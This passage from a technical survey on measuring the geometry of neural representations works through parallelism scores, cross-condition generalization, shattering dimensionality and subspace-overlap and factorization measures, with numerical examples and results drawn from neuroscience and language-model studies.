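They therefore match each condition in one group with a different condition in the other and compute the average cosine between the resulting vectors. They repeat this for every possible matching and report the highest average. With m conditions there are (m/2)! matchings, which is 2 for 4 conditions, 24 for 8, 40,320 for 16 and about 21 trillion for 32, so the method soon becomes impractical.

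With two concepts, the alternative pairing compares red squares with blue circles, and blue squares with red circles. Subtracting the means gives 2(a + b) and 2(a − b), so b takes the place of d. If a, b and d are at right angles to one another and have lengths 2, 0.5 and 1.5, the two pairings give very different scores:

| Pairing for shape | Difference vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour | 2(a + d) and 2(a − d) | (4 − 2.25) / (4 + 2.25) = 0.28 |
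| Different colours | 2(a + b) and 2(a − b) | (4 − 0.25) / (4 + 0.25) = 0.88 |

The score is 0.28 for the known pairings and 0.88 at its maximum, and both correctly describe the same four points. Because b is so short, the points lie close to a rectangle with sides 2a and 2d. One side corresponds to shape and the other to the product s·c, which is +1 for red squares and blue circles. The shape direction hardly changes with s·c but changes a lot with colour. In the extreme case where b is zero and d is as long as a, the known pairing gives 0 and the best pairing gives 1.

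The known pairing is the right choice for testing whether the shape direction found among red objects also applies to blue ones, and it gives 0.28. It also suits any other question about transfer across a named concept, including the positive cone of the linear representation hypothesis. The maximum over pairings is useful for searching through many dichotomies when the remaining structure is unlabeled. It shows whether the conditions can be matched so that a dichotomy has a consistent direction, but the best matching may not correspond to anything the researcher had in mind.

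When labels exist, it is useful to report the score for the known pairing, the maximum score, and the pairing that gave the maximum. The maximum is always at least as high as the score for the known pairing, and a large gap suggests that the network organises the conditions by a different variable. Picking the best of 24 averages also raises the score of a random code, so the two scores need different chance levels.

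Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of the monkeys' task and also scored all 35 dichotomies of eight conditions. In a separate experiment, they trained models to make the difference vectors for each variable parallel, using known pairings. For each of three variables (context, response and outcome), they computed the difference vectors in the four settings of the other two and penalised the angles between them. If the penalty had used the best pairing instead, the models could have reduced it by aligning the vectors between conditions that differ in several variables.

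The unscaled ratio R is easier to maximize over matchings than PS. The average difference between the two groups is the same for every matching, so R is highest for the matching whose difference vectors have the smallest total squared length. Finding that matching is an assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve even with hundreds of conditions. This method doesn't work for PS, because PS divides each vector by its length, which changes with the matching.

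### Concepts with more than two values

The formula works for any list of n difference vectors, so the contexts don't have to come from binary concepts. A concept with several values needs one more step, because it has no single difference vector per context.

In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of people following instructions made of three rules: a logic rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. Each rule had four possible values, which gives 64 combinations. The logic rules were "both", "not both", "either" and "neither". To compare "both" with "either", they kept the other two rules fixed and subtracted one activity pattern from the other. The 4 × 4 settings of the other rules gave 16 difference vectors, and they combined the cosines between these vectors into one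 score. They did this for all six pairs of logic rules and averaged the six scores.

The formula in the paper divides the sum of cosines by 16, the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors form 120 pairs, so the mean is the sum divided by 120 (or by 240 if the sum counts each pair in both orders).

The six scores are not independent, because in every context the vector from "neither" to "both" is the sum of the vectors from "neither" to "either" and from "either" to "both". Each value also belongs to three pairs, so one value that behaves differently affects three scores. If only the pattern for "neither" shifts with the context, the three pairs without it score 1. If the other three score 0.4, the average is 0.7, which can look like moderate consistency across all pairs. Ito and colleagues also plot the score for every pair of rules, which shows such cases.

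A concept with four values may also split into two binary ones. "Not both" and "neither" are the negations of "both" and "either", so the logic rule combines a choice of operation with a choice of whether to negate it. Two of the six comparisons then change both the operation and the negation. The binary analysis would measure the two separately, while the four-value analysis is better for values that lack this structure, such as four fingers.

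Zeng and Wang's task includes a four-valued concept of this second kind, the made-up word shown on each trial. For each of the six pairs of words, they computed the score for word identity across the two contexts and the score for context across the two words. In sessions where the models inferred a change of context from one mistake, the scores averaged 0.97 for word identity and 0.50 for context. Averaging over the two concepts would have hidden this difference.

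### Word pairs as contexts

Researchers who study word vectors use a similar measure. In "France–Paris" and "China–Beijing", the concept is whether a word names a country or its capital, and each pair acts as a context. The difference vector, which they call an *offset*, is the capital's vector minus the country's.

The traditional analogy test adds the offset from "France" to "Paris" to the vector for "China" and checks whether "Beijing" is the nearest word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) show in *Analogies minus analogy test* that success depends largely on "China" and "Beijing" already being close together. The test also excludes the three given words ("France", "Paris" and "China") from the possible answers. For inflections such as plurals, word2vec vectors got 69% of the analogies right under this rule, but only 10% when the given words were allowed as answers.

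Fournier and colleagues measure the offsets directly, by averaging the cosines between all pairs of offsets in a relation. This "offset concentration score" has the same formula as the parallelism score, with one vector per word pair. They also consider the average cosine between each offset and the mean direction, which turns out to be the length |u| from the identity:

mean cosine to the mean direction = (1/n) Σ vᵢ·u/|u| = u·u/|u| = |u|

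This number looks much better than the average over pairs. For 50 word pairs, a pairwise average of 0.30 corresponds to a mean-direction cosine of 0.56. Even a pairwise average of 0 would give 0.14, because each offset is included in the mean it is compared with. Readers therefore need to know which of the two a reported "average cosine" is.

A positive average does not prove that the right words belong together. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing also points roughly from the first region to the second. Fournier and colleagues test for this by shuffling the second words within each relation. Their "pairing consistency score" is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the true pairs are no more parallel than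 the shuffled ones. For the word2vec vectors, they found:

| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (such as plurals) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Factual (such as capitals) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (such as synonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The factual relations look more regular than word formation because their mean cosine is higher, but most of their parallelism remains after shuffling. Randomly pairing words from two mismatched factual categories gave a higher mean cosine (0.260) than the true pairs.

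Fournier and colleagues use the alternative pairings as a baseline that the true pairing should beat, whereas Bernardi and colleagues search them for the best score. In the example with lengths 2, 0.5 and 1.5, the true pairing gives 0.28 and the only alternative gives 0.88. The pairing consistency is therefore 0, the worst possible value, while the maximum over pairings is 0.88, which looks excellent.

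Whether the pairing matters depends on the use. A probe that distinguishes capitals from countries needs only a consistent direction between the two groups, but an edit that turns "China" into "Beijing" rather than "Paris" also needs the correct pairing.

Yang and colleagues applied the averaged score to word pairs in Google's language model Gemma 4. They studied 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs, which give 3,160 cosines. The mean cosine in the final layer was only 0.21, yet probes trained on half of the pairs identified the language of the words in the other half with 94% accuracy. By the identity, a mean of 0.21 over 80 pairs gives |u| = 0.47, so the typical difference vector is about 62 degrees from the mean direction. Most of each vector is specific to its word pair, but these pair-specific parts point in many directions and largely cancel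 when a probe is trained on 40 pairs.

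## Measures based on linear classifiers

The parallelism score compares the angles between condition means. It does not tell us how often a probe trained on red objects would be right about blue ones. That also depends on how far apart the means are, how much single inputs vary around them, and where the probe puts its boundary. A more direct test is to train the probe and count its mistakes. Researchers do this in three ways:

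| Measure | The classifier learns from | We test it on | We average over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | some inputs from every condition | other inputs from the same conditions | random divisions of the inputs |
| Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) | inputs from some conditions | inputs from the remaining conditions | choices of training conditions |
| Shattering dimensionality (SD) | some inputs from every condition | other inputs from the same conditions | all balanced dichotomies |

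### Ordinary decoding

To decode shape, one trains a classifier on part of the data from all conditions and tests it on the rest. Zeng and Wang used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the samples into five parts and testing on each part a classifier trained on the other four. Bernardi and colleagues had few trials per condition, so they tested on five random trials from each, trained on the others (at least ten), and repeated this 1,000 times. Because they had recorded most of their neurons at different times, they built activity vectors for the whole population by combining neurons' responses from different trials of the same condition, which discards any correlations between neurons within a condition.

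The *nearest-mean classifier* is simple enough to analyse by hand. It averages the training inputs of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them, so its weight vector is the difference of means.

Suppose activations vary normally around their condition mean, with standard deviation σ in every direction. If a condition mean lies on the correct side of the boundary, at distance t from it, the classifier correctly labels a fraction Φ(t/σ) of that condition's activations. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. If the mean lies on the wrong side, t is negative and the accuracy for that condition is below 50%.

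In the running example, let a = (2, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and σ = 1. The squares average (2, 0, 0) and the circles (−2, 0, 0). All four condition means lie 2 units from the boundary, so the classifier gets 98% of shapes right. For colour, the distance is 1 and the accuracy is 84%. Ordinary decoding does not reveal that colour has a parallelism score of 0, because the classifier is trained on both shapes and can use the one direction that works for both.

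### Testing on conditions the classifier has not seen

CCGP withholds whole conditions from the classifier. Take the eight conditions that result from shape, colour and size, four of which contain squares and four circles. Bernardi and colleagues and Zeng and Wang both use this procedure:

1. Set aside one of the square conditions and one of the circle conditions.
2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish squares from circles in the other six conditions.
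3. Measure its accuracy on the two conditions set aside.
4. Do this for all 4 × 4 = 16 choices and average the results.

Both groups used a *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Zeng and Wang drew 15 samples from each condition to weight the conditions equally, and averaged the results over ten such draws. They rescaled each dimension using the mean and standard deviation of only the training samples, so that the test conditions did not influence the classifier.

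The withheld conditions are new to the classifier but not to the network or animal that produced the activations. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that their monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times. They assume that transfer to conditions withheld from the classifier is a good proxy for transfer to truly new situations.

One can also train on one or two conditions per side, which gives 16 or 36 splits respectively. Bernardi and colleagues note that larger training sets usually generalize better. With one condition per side, the classifier may have to learn shape from large red squares and small blue circles, and could just as well learn colour or size instead. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* avoids this by training within a single context, such as large red objects, and testing in all the others. With k concepts, this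 takes 2^(k−1) classifiers, each tested in 2^(k−1) − 1 contexts.

Uselis and colleagues' theorem on transfer to unseen combinations covers two other designs. In one, the classifier trains on just over half of the conditions (2^(k−1) + 1, where k is the number of concepts). In the other, it trains on one starting condition and the k conditions that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, this second design uses 11 of the 1,024 conditions.

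The number of training conditions can greatly change the result. Suppose that we label size as a third concept in the running example, but the network ignores it. Large red squares then have the same mean as small red squares, so with three training conditions per side, every withheld condition has the same mean as one of the training conditions. An SVM trained on the condition means gets 98% for shape and 84% for colour, the same as in ordinary decoding. But a classifier that learns colour from squares alone performs at chance on circles, as the next calculation shows. To test whether shape transfers across colour, we should train the classifier on all the red conditions and test it on all the blue ones.

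Another choice is whether to train the classifier on condition means or on single samples. Its boundary depends only on the arrangement of the means in the first case, but also on the noise in the second. Bernardi and colleagues describe both methods and always test on single samples. For their main results, they used 10,000 resampled trials per condition.

### A formula for transfer between two contexts

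With two concepts, we can work out CCGP exactly for the nearest-mean classifier. Train it on red objects (c = +1) and test it on blue ones (c = −1). The training means are

- red squares: m + a + b + d
- red circles: m − a + b − d

Their difference is 2(a + d), so the weight vector points along a + d. The boundary passes through their midpoint, m + b. The blue mean for shape s is m − b + s(a − d). Subtracting the midpoint leaves s(a − d) − 2b, and projecting this onto the direction of a + d gives the signed distance from the boundary:

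score(s) = [s(|a|² − |d|²) − 2b·(a + d)] / |a + d|

The classifier is right about most blue squares if score(+1) is positive, and about most blue circles if score(−1) is negative. Its accuracy on blue objects is

½ Φ(score(+1)/σ) + ½ Φ(−score(−1)/σ)

The term with s moves squares and circles in opposite directions. Since |a|² − |d|² is the dot product of a + d and a − d, this term equals s·|a − d| times the parallelism score. Here |a − d| is half the distance between the blue squares and the blue circles. Transfer therefore requires both parallel shape vectors and a wide enough separation between squares and circles in the test context.

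When the colour changes from red to blue, the term with b shifts the representations of both shapes by −2b. If part of this shift lies along the probe's direction, the probe may still rank blue squares above blue circles, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

For shape in the running example, a + d = (2, 0, 1) has length 2.24, and b is at right angles to it. The score is 3/2.24 = 1.34 for squares and −1.34 for circles, which gives 91%. For colour, b takes the place of a, and |b|² − |d|² is zero, so transfer is at chance:

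| Concept | Ordinary decoding | Within the training context | Transfer to the other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| Colour | 84% | 92% | 50% |

A colour probe trained only on squares classifies squares more accurately (92%) than the probe trained on all the data (84%), because it also uses the interaction component, which separates red squares from blue ones. Among circles, that component has the opposite sign and cancels the contribution from b.

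The parallelogram with a = (2, 0, 0), b = (1, 1, 0) and d = 0 shows the effect of the threshold. The term with s is 2 for squares and −2 for circles, and the term with b subtracts 2 from both. Blue squares therefore score 0 and blue circles score −4, so the classifier gets half of the blue squares right and nearly all of the blue circles. The direction still separates the two shapes, but the boundary is misplaced. Listing the accuracy for each class separately shows this, whereas the average of 75% looks like moderately good transfer.

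If |a| is greater than |d|, the average cannot fall below 50%, however large the shift is, because when accuracy on one class is below 50%, accuracy on the other is above 50% by at least as much. If |d| is greater, the average is always below 50%. So with this classifier and this kind of noise, transfer accuracy is above chance exactly when the parallelism score is positive. How far above chance it is depends on the lengths and the threshold, which don't affect the parallelism score.

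Transfer can also be better in one direction than in the other. If a = (2, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and d = (1, 0, 0), the shapes are three times as far apart among red objects as among blue ones. A classifier trained on red objects gets 84% of the blue ones right, while one trained on blue objects gets 99.9% of the red ones right. CCGP averages the two accuracies.

Some studies test transfer in only one direction. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) trained a classifier on brain activity related to where a person was looking on a screen, then applied it to activity related to the person's own position and to the positions of the prey. Transfer to the position of the prey the person had not chosen was no better than chance (44%). This result does not rule out successful transfer from that prey's position to gaze position.

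### Re-centring the test context

Yang and colleagues prove a simpler relation between parallelism and transfer (their Proposition 1). Their probe is the red shape vector scaled to length 1. Before applying it to blue inputs, they subtract the midpoint of the two blue means. The steps are short:

1. After the subtraction, the blue means lie at +u/2 and −u/2, where u is the blue shape vector.
2. Projected onto the probe, they lie at +|u|·PS/2 and −|u|·PS/2.
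3. The probe predicts "square" above zero and "circle" below it, so it makes a mistake when noise carries an input across zero.

If the projected inputs are roughly normal with standard deviation σ around each mean, both shapes have the same error rate:

error ≈ Φ(−|u|·PS / 2σ)

The error is 50% when PS is zero and higher when PS is negative. Since u = 2(a − d), |u|·PS/2 is the part of our score that separates the shapes. Re-centring has removed the other part, 2b·(a + d). In the running example, re-centring leaves the error at 9% because b was already at right angles to the probe. In the parallelogram, it reduces the error from 25% to 2%.

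Yang and colleagues also trained a deep network on artificial data with two concepts and measured how well a probe trained on red inputs classified blue ones. The formula closely approximated the measured error. It implies that the error falls as the parallelism score rises if |u| and σ stay the same. Parallelism scores alone are therefore a poor guide to which of two layers or networks will have better probe transfer, unless their separation relative to the noise is similar.

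Re-centring requires information about the test context. Finding the midpoint of the blue means needs labelled blue squares and circles, which a CCGP test withholds from the classifier. If the two shapes are equally common, the average of all blue inputs gives the same point without labels. But if 80% of the blue inputs are squares, that average lies 60% of the way from the midpoint to the mean of the squares, and the classifier will misclassify many squares. Someone using a probe on new data seldom knows these proportions.

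The re-centred error therefore tests only the direction, while ordinary CCGP tests the direction and the threshold together. Reporting both is useful because a probe's threshold is much easier to repair than its direction.

One can also measure the causes of the two problems separately. Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained recurrent networks to act at a particular time and place. They calculated how much of the variance in activity depended on the combination of time and place, and the angle between the main directions for time and for place. If the combination contributes nothing, the states form a grid of parallelograms. In our terms, d = 0, so directions transfer. If the angle is also 90 degrees, the parallelograms are rectangles and b is at right angles to a, so thresholds transfer too.

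### Support vector machines and logistic regression

An SVM trained on only the two training means, one per class, draws the same boundary as the nearest-mean classifier, because the widest-margin boundary between two points passes through their midpoint at right angles to the line joining them. Logistic regression also approaches this boundary if trained long enough. When a flat boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the widest margin, a known result that Uselis and colleagues use in their proof. The transfer formula therefore also holds for these classifiers when they are trained on the two means.

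The classifiers differ once there are several conditions per class. Suppose shape, colour and size define eight conditions and do not interact, and their effects are at right angles with lengths 2, 1 and 1. Colour then has a parallelism score of 1. If we withhold large red squares and small blue circles, two of the three remaining red conditions contain circles and two of the three remaining blue ones contain squares, so red is now associated with circles.

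A nearest-mean classifier is affected by this correlation. Its weight vector tilts towards circles, which shifts the withheld red squares towards the blue side, and it classifies only 30% of the withheld inputs correctly (again with σ = 1). Its average accuracy over all 16 splits is 57%. An SVM trained on the same six means is unaffected by the correlation, because the gap between the classes is widest exactly along the colour effect, and its accuracy is 84% in every split. A CCGP of 57% would have suggested a poor representation, although the low score was due to the choice of classifier.

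An SVM or logistic regression trained on noisy single samples has the same problem to some extent. When the representations of red and blue inputs overlap, relying a little on shape reduces the training loss.

Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can also turn the weight vector away from the line between the means. For normally distributed noise with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the neurons vary and how they vary together, logistic regression with ample data arrives at the weight vector w = Σ⁻¹(a + d). This gives less weight to noisy neurons. The distance from the boundary, in standard deviations of the noise, is then

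[s·w·(a − d) − 2w·b] / √(wᵀΣw)

which reduces to score(s)/σ when the noise is equal in every direction. Here is the running example with the standard deviation of a single neuron raised from 1 to 2 (the classifiers learn shape from red objects):

| Noisier neuron | Classifier | Weight vector | Accuracy on red | Accuracy on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (carries a) | nearest-mean | (2, 0, 1) | 89% | 77% |
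| First (carries a) | logistic regression | (0.5, 0, 1) | 92% | 50% |
| Third (carries d) | nearest-mean | (2, 0, 1) | 96% | 86% |
| Third (carries d) | logistic regression | (2, 0, 0.25) | 98% | 97% |

When the first neuron is noisy, logistic regression shifts weight to the third, which reliably indicates shape among red objects but is misleading among blue ones. Trained on red objects, it beats the nearest-mean classifier on them but does no better than chance on blue ones. When the third neuron is noisy, logistic regression shifts weight away from it, and therefore from the interaction component, so transfer to blue objects is nearly perfect. The parallelism score for shape is 0.6 regardless of which neuron is noisy, because the noise does not change the condition means.

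With real data, the number of samples also matters. If there are more neurons than samples, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training set, even when the labels are random, and the SVM then fits its boundary to chance patterns in the sample. Bernardi and colleagues drew 10,000 resampled trials per condition to have many more trials than neurons.

### Shattering dimensionality

A network might have to act on any grouping of the conditions, not only the concepts a researcher has named. Bernardi and colleagues decode every balanced dichotomy (a split of the conditions into two equal groups) in the ordinary way and average the accuracies to find out how many groupings a linear classifier could read out. Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies: shape, colour, and the grouping of red squares with blue circles. Eight conditions have 35, sixteen have 6,435, and 32 have about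 300 million, so larger sets require a random sample of dichotomies.

SD is high for codes without any structure and lower for disentangled codes, whose regularity prevents a flat boundary from separating most dichotomies. If the eight means are at right angles to one another, as they nearly are in a large random code, a flat boundary can separate all 35 dichotomies. If they sit at the corners of a cube with each concept along its own edge, as in a disentangled code, it can separate only seven. Three of these are the concepts themselves, and the other four are majority votes, such as whether an input has at least two of the properties square, red and large.

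The average also gives the 3 named concepts no more weight than the other 32 dichotomies, and the classifiers are tested only on conditions included in their training data. SD therefore measures flexibility, the range of yes/no answers a later layer could obtain with one flat boundary. It does not measure whether a concept keeps its direction across contexts.

The lowest values of SD also need careful interpretation, because a network that encodes only one binary concept can still score 0.63. Suppose it encodes that concept without noise, so that the eight means collapse onto two points. A linear classifier then decodes one dichotomy perfectly. In 16 others, each group has three conditions at one point and one at the other, which gives 75% accuracy. In the remaining 18, each group is split evenly between the two points, which gives 50%. SD is therefore (1 + 16 × 0.75 + 18 × 0.5)/35 = 0.63.

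Flexibility has practical uses, and one of them is keeping track of which properties belong together. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied monkeys that chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. If the brain simply adds an effect of value to an effect of position, it can represent both values and both positions but not which value goes with which position. The same problem arises for shapes and colours if a network represents two objects by adding their activation vectors:

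- red square and blue circle: 2m + 2d
- blue square and red circle: 2m − 2d

Without the interaction component, the two scenes have identical representations. Johnston and colleagues describe the four combinations of value and position as a rectangle plus perturbations in further dimensions. The rectangle allows a decoder trained to read value on one side to work on the other, while the perturbations preserve which value belongs to which side. Larger perturbations therefore reduce binding errors but increase generalization errors.

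The trade-off is mild, however, when the means are far apart compared with the noise. Let a and b both have length 3, let d be at right angles to them, and keep σ at 1. With a nearest-mean classifier, shape and colour have the same CCGP:

| Length of d | Parallelism score | CCGP | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 99% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 92% | 99% |
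| 3 | 0 | 50% | 99.9% |

At a length of 1.5, the classifier decodes all three dichotomies well and still transfers almost perfectly. Both measures are accuracies, which hardly change once a mean is more than two standard deviations from the boundary. So the representation can lose some of its margin for shape and colour and gain a margin for their product while both measures stay high. In their simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of such distorted squares with both high CCGP and high SD.

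A principal component analysis, which looks for the directions with the most variance, could easily miss the third dimension in this example because that dimension accounts for only 11% of the variance between the condition means. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a representation can have a high SD even when a few components describe it well, if the noise is small in the directions that matter. With twice as much noise, the same four means would have a CCGP of 84% and an SD of 88%.

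## Measuring whether different concepts use separate directions

The parallelism score compares shape with shape and colour with colour, so both concepts can score 1 even if they share a single direction. To find out whether they do, we have to compare the effect of shape, a, with the effect of colour, b.

### The cosine between two effects

The simplest measure is the cosine between the two context-averaged directions:

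cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between a and b is 0 in the running example, where a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), and 0.71 in the parallelogram, where b = (1, 1, 0). Its sign carries no information about separation, because it flips if we label circles +1 instead of squares. We should average absolute or squared cosines over many pairs of concepts, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel.

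The vector from the mean of the blue circles to the mean of the red squares is 2(a + b), and the vector from the mean of the red circles to the mean of the blue squares is 2(a − b). The interaction component d cancels in both. Since |a + b|² − |a − b|² = 4a·b, the effects a and b are at right angles exactly when these two vectors are equally long. In the running example, both have length √20.

Because d drops out, the cosine between a and b can miss overlap within a context. Among red objects, the shape vector points along a + d = (2, 0, 1), and among squares, the colour vector points along b + d = (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 1/√10 = 0.32. The corresponding cosine is also 0.32 for blue circles, but −0.32 for red circles and blue squares. Someone who edits red squares will therefore find some overlap between shape and colour even though a and b are orthogonal.

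### Concepts that need more than one direction

A concept with several values, such as a person's profession, can occupy a plane or a larger *subspace* (all the points reachable by combining a given set of directions). Two such subspaces have several angles between them, called *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already chosen. To compute these angles, one uses perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace as the columns of two matrices, U and V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

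A common summary is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 if one contains the other. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, but so do two planes with both principal angles at 45 degrees, so it helps to list the angles too.

This overlap treats every direction in a subspace as equally important. The alternative is to measure what fraction of one concept's variance lies in the other's subspace. Suppose that position produces a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along a second, and that size produces variance only along the second. All of the variance due to size lies in the position subspace, but only 10% of the variance due to position lies in the size subspace. So both values have to be reported.

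*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) applied such measures to small transformers trained on sequences from five hidden processes. Each token stood for a combination of the five processes' outputs, but the model received only an arbitrary number for each combination. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions (two each), compared with 242 for their joint state. To find the subspace of one process, the researchers varied only its outputs, centred the activations, repeated this for many settings of the other four, and extracted the directions with the most variance.

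After training, capturing 95% of the variance took 14 dimensions when the five processes were counted separately and 12 when they were pooled. Before training, the separate count was far higher than the pooled one, so the processes must have shared directions. The count is a weak test of orthogonality, because two equally strong directions count as two dimensions at the 95% threshold once they are 26 degrees apart. The direct overlap measure, which is more convincing, fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, though only in the two leading directions of each, where the information should be according to the theory.

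One can also test separation with probes. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, find a subspace for one concept, then train probes for another concept on the activations inside the subspace and on what remains after removing it. If the concepts are well separated, the probes' error rate is high inside the subspace (high *purity*) and low after removal (low *interference*).

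Naowarat and colleagues tried this on short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders, using the language model BERT. Removing the gender subspace left profession as easy to decode as before. But removing the profession subspace made gender harder to decode, at least when they found the subspace with LEACE, a method designed to stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept. They attribute the asymmetry to the sizes of the subspaces. Gender takes up one dimension, which is unlikely to overlap much with anything, so it is unsurprising that removing it didn't make profession harder to decode.

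They also found that logistic regression and LEACE identified different subspaces for the same concept, and that probes could read the concept equally well from either. Removing the logistic regression subspace left much of the concept readable elsewhere. This complicates every measure in this section, because if a network stores a concept redundantly, the angle between a gender direction and a profession subspace depends on how one estimates them.

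Two concepts can have separate subspaces even if they share neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a search for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in the language model Pythia 410M. The two scores for retrieving the right kind of sentence were 0.33 and 0.16 when each subspace had to consist of whole neurons, and rose to 0.85 and 0.67 when the search could rotate the activation space first.

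### Lindsey and Issa's factorization score

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, turned the variance share into a score for any property of a visual scene. For the camera viewpoint, for example, the procedure for a network is:

1. Take 100 base scenes and make ten versions of each that differ only in viewpoint.
2. Compute the variance of the activations over the ten versions, add it up over neurons, and average over the scenes.
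3. Average the ten versions of each scene, which removes most of the effect of viewpoint. Find the leading principal components of the 100 averages that together contain 90% of their variance. These span the subspace of the other properties.
4. Project the activations onto that subspace and compute the viewpoint variance again.

Then

factorization = 1 − (viewpoint variance inside the other properties' subspace) / (total viewpoint variance)

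For two binary concepts without an interaction, this is 1 − cos²(a, b). With an interaction, we can work it out from the decomposition. The shape vectors point along a + d and a − d, and the subspace of the other concept is the line along b. If b̂ is b scaled to length 1, averaging over the two colours gives

factorization of shape = 1 − [(a·b̂)² + (d·b̂)²] / (|a|² + |d|²)

In the running example, both a and d are at right angles to b, so the score is 1 for shape. It is also 1 for colour, even though colour's parallelism score is 0. Lindsey and Issa state that their score does not require parallel coding within a concept's subspace. The interaction lowers the score only if it has a component along the other concept's direction. If d were (0, 1, 0), the network would distinguish colours only among squares, and shape would score 0.8 even though a and b would still be orthogonal.

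The 90% threshold is arbitrary, so Lindsey and Issa also define a version without one. Let C₁ be the covariance matrix of the activations when only the chosen property varies, and C₂ the covariance matrix when the others vary. The score is

1 − tr(C₁ᵀC₂) / √[tr(C₁ᵀC₁) · tr(C₂ᵀC₂)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is 1 minus the cosine between the two matrices, read as long lists of numbers. For two concepts with one direction each, it again gives 1 − cos²(a, b). Both versions led to the same main conclusions.

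Lindsey and Issa compared recordings from two stages of the monkey visual system, area V4 and the later inferior temporal cortex (IT). Object identity was more separate from position and background in IT than in V4. In both areas, the separation was greater than in a control with shuffled object labels. They needed this control because a higher-dimensional code scores higher even without any special arrangement.

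To test whether the separation matters for decoding, they rotated the mean responses to 64 objects in the data so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. The rotation preserved the distances between the means and the spread around each mean. Decoding of object identity became much worse in both areas. Because only the relative orientation changed, this is better evidence than a correlation would be, and it shows that a linear decoder benefits from the separation. It does not show that the monkey's brain reads out the information this way.

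### An error formula for tasks that share latent variables

None of these scores measures how much a given overlap impairs a readout's performance. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derives this effect for one simple kind of readout. Each input has k underlying properties, or *latent variables*, such as size and position, which can be continuous. Each task is a yes/no question whose answer depends on whether a randomly weighted sum of the latent variables is positive. The readout learns from p labelled examples by adding up the activation vectors of the positive examples and subtracting those of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, this amounts to a difference-of-means probe.

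Averaged over all such tasks, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is

E = (1/π) · arctan √[ π / (2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 ]

The four statistics come from three covariance matrices. Ψ holds the covariances among neurons, Ω those among latent variables, and Φ those between neurons and latent variables, with one column per latent variable. H = Ψ − ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ is the part of the neurons' covariance that the latent variables do not explain linearly.

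| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neural–latent correlation, c | tr(ΦΦᵀ) / (tr Ψ · tr Ω) | how strongly the neurons vary with the latent variables |
| Dimension, PR | (tr Ψ)² / tr(Ψ²) | over how many directions the activity spreads |
| Signal–signal factorization, f | tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / [tr Ω · tr(ΦᵀΦΩ⁻¹ΦᵀΦ)] | how separate the latent variables' directions are |
| Signal–noise factorization, s | tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / [tr Ω · tr(ΦᵀHΦ)] | how little noise lies along those directions |

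The error falls if any one of them rises while the others stay the same. The term with c and PR shrinks as p grows, so it matters mainly when examples are scarce. The terms with f and s remain however many examples there are.

The factorization term f is easier to understand if the latent variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The columns of Φ are then their coding directions φ₁, …, φₖ, and

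1/f = k · Σ (φᵢ·φⱼ)² / (Σ |φᵢ|²)²

where the upper sum runs over all pairs, including each direction with itself. If all the directions have the same length, the lengths cancel. The k pairs of a direction with itself contribute 1 each, which leaves

1/f = 1 + (k − 1) · (mean squared cosine between different directions)

So f is 1 if all directions are orthogonal and 1/k if they all coincide. An earlier version of the paper, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), omits the squares from its simplified formula but includes them in the general one. In that version's artificial networks and monkey recordings, 1/f was almost exactly linear in the mean squared cosine, so differences in length hardly mattered there.

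A low f can mean that the coding directions overlap or only that the network represents some variables more strongly than others. For balanced, independent binary concepts, the coding directions are our a and b. In the running example, these are orthogonal with lengths 2 and 1, so 1/f = 2 × (16 + 1)/25 = 1.36. Two directions of equal length would need a cosine of 0.6 to give the same value.

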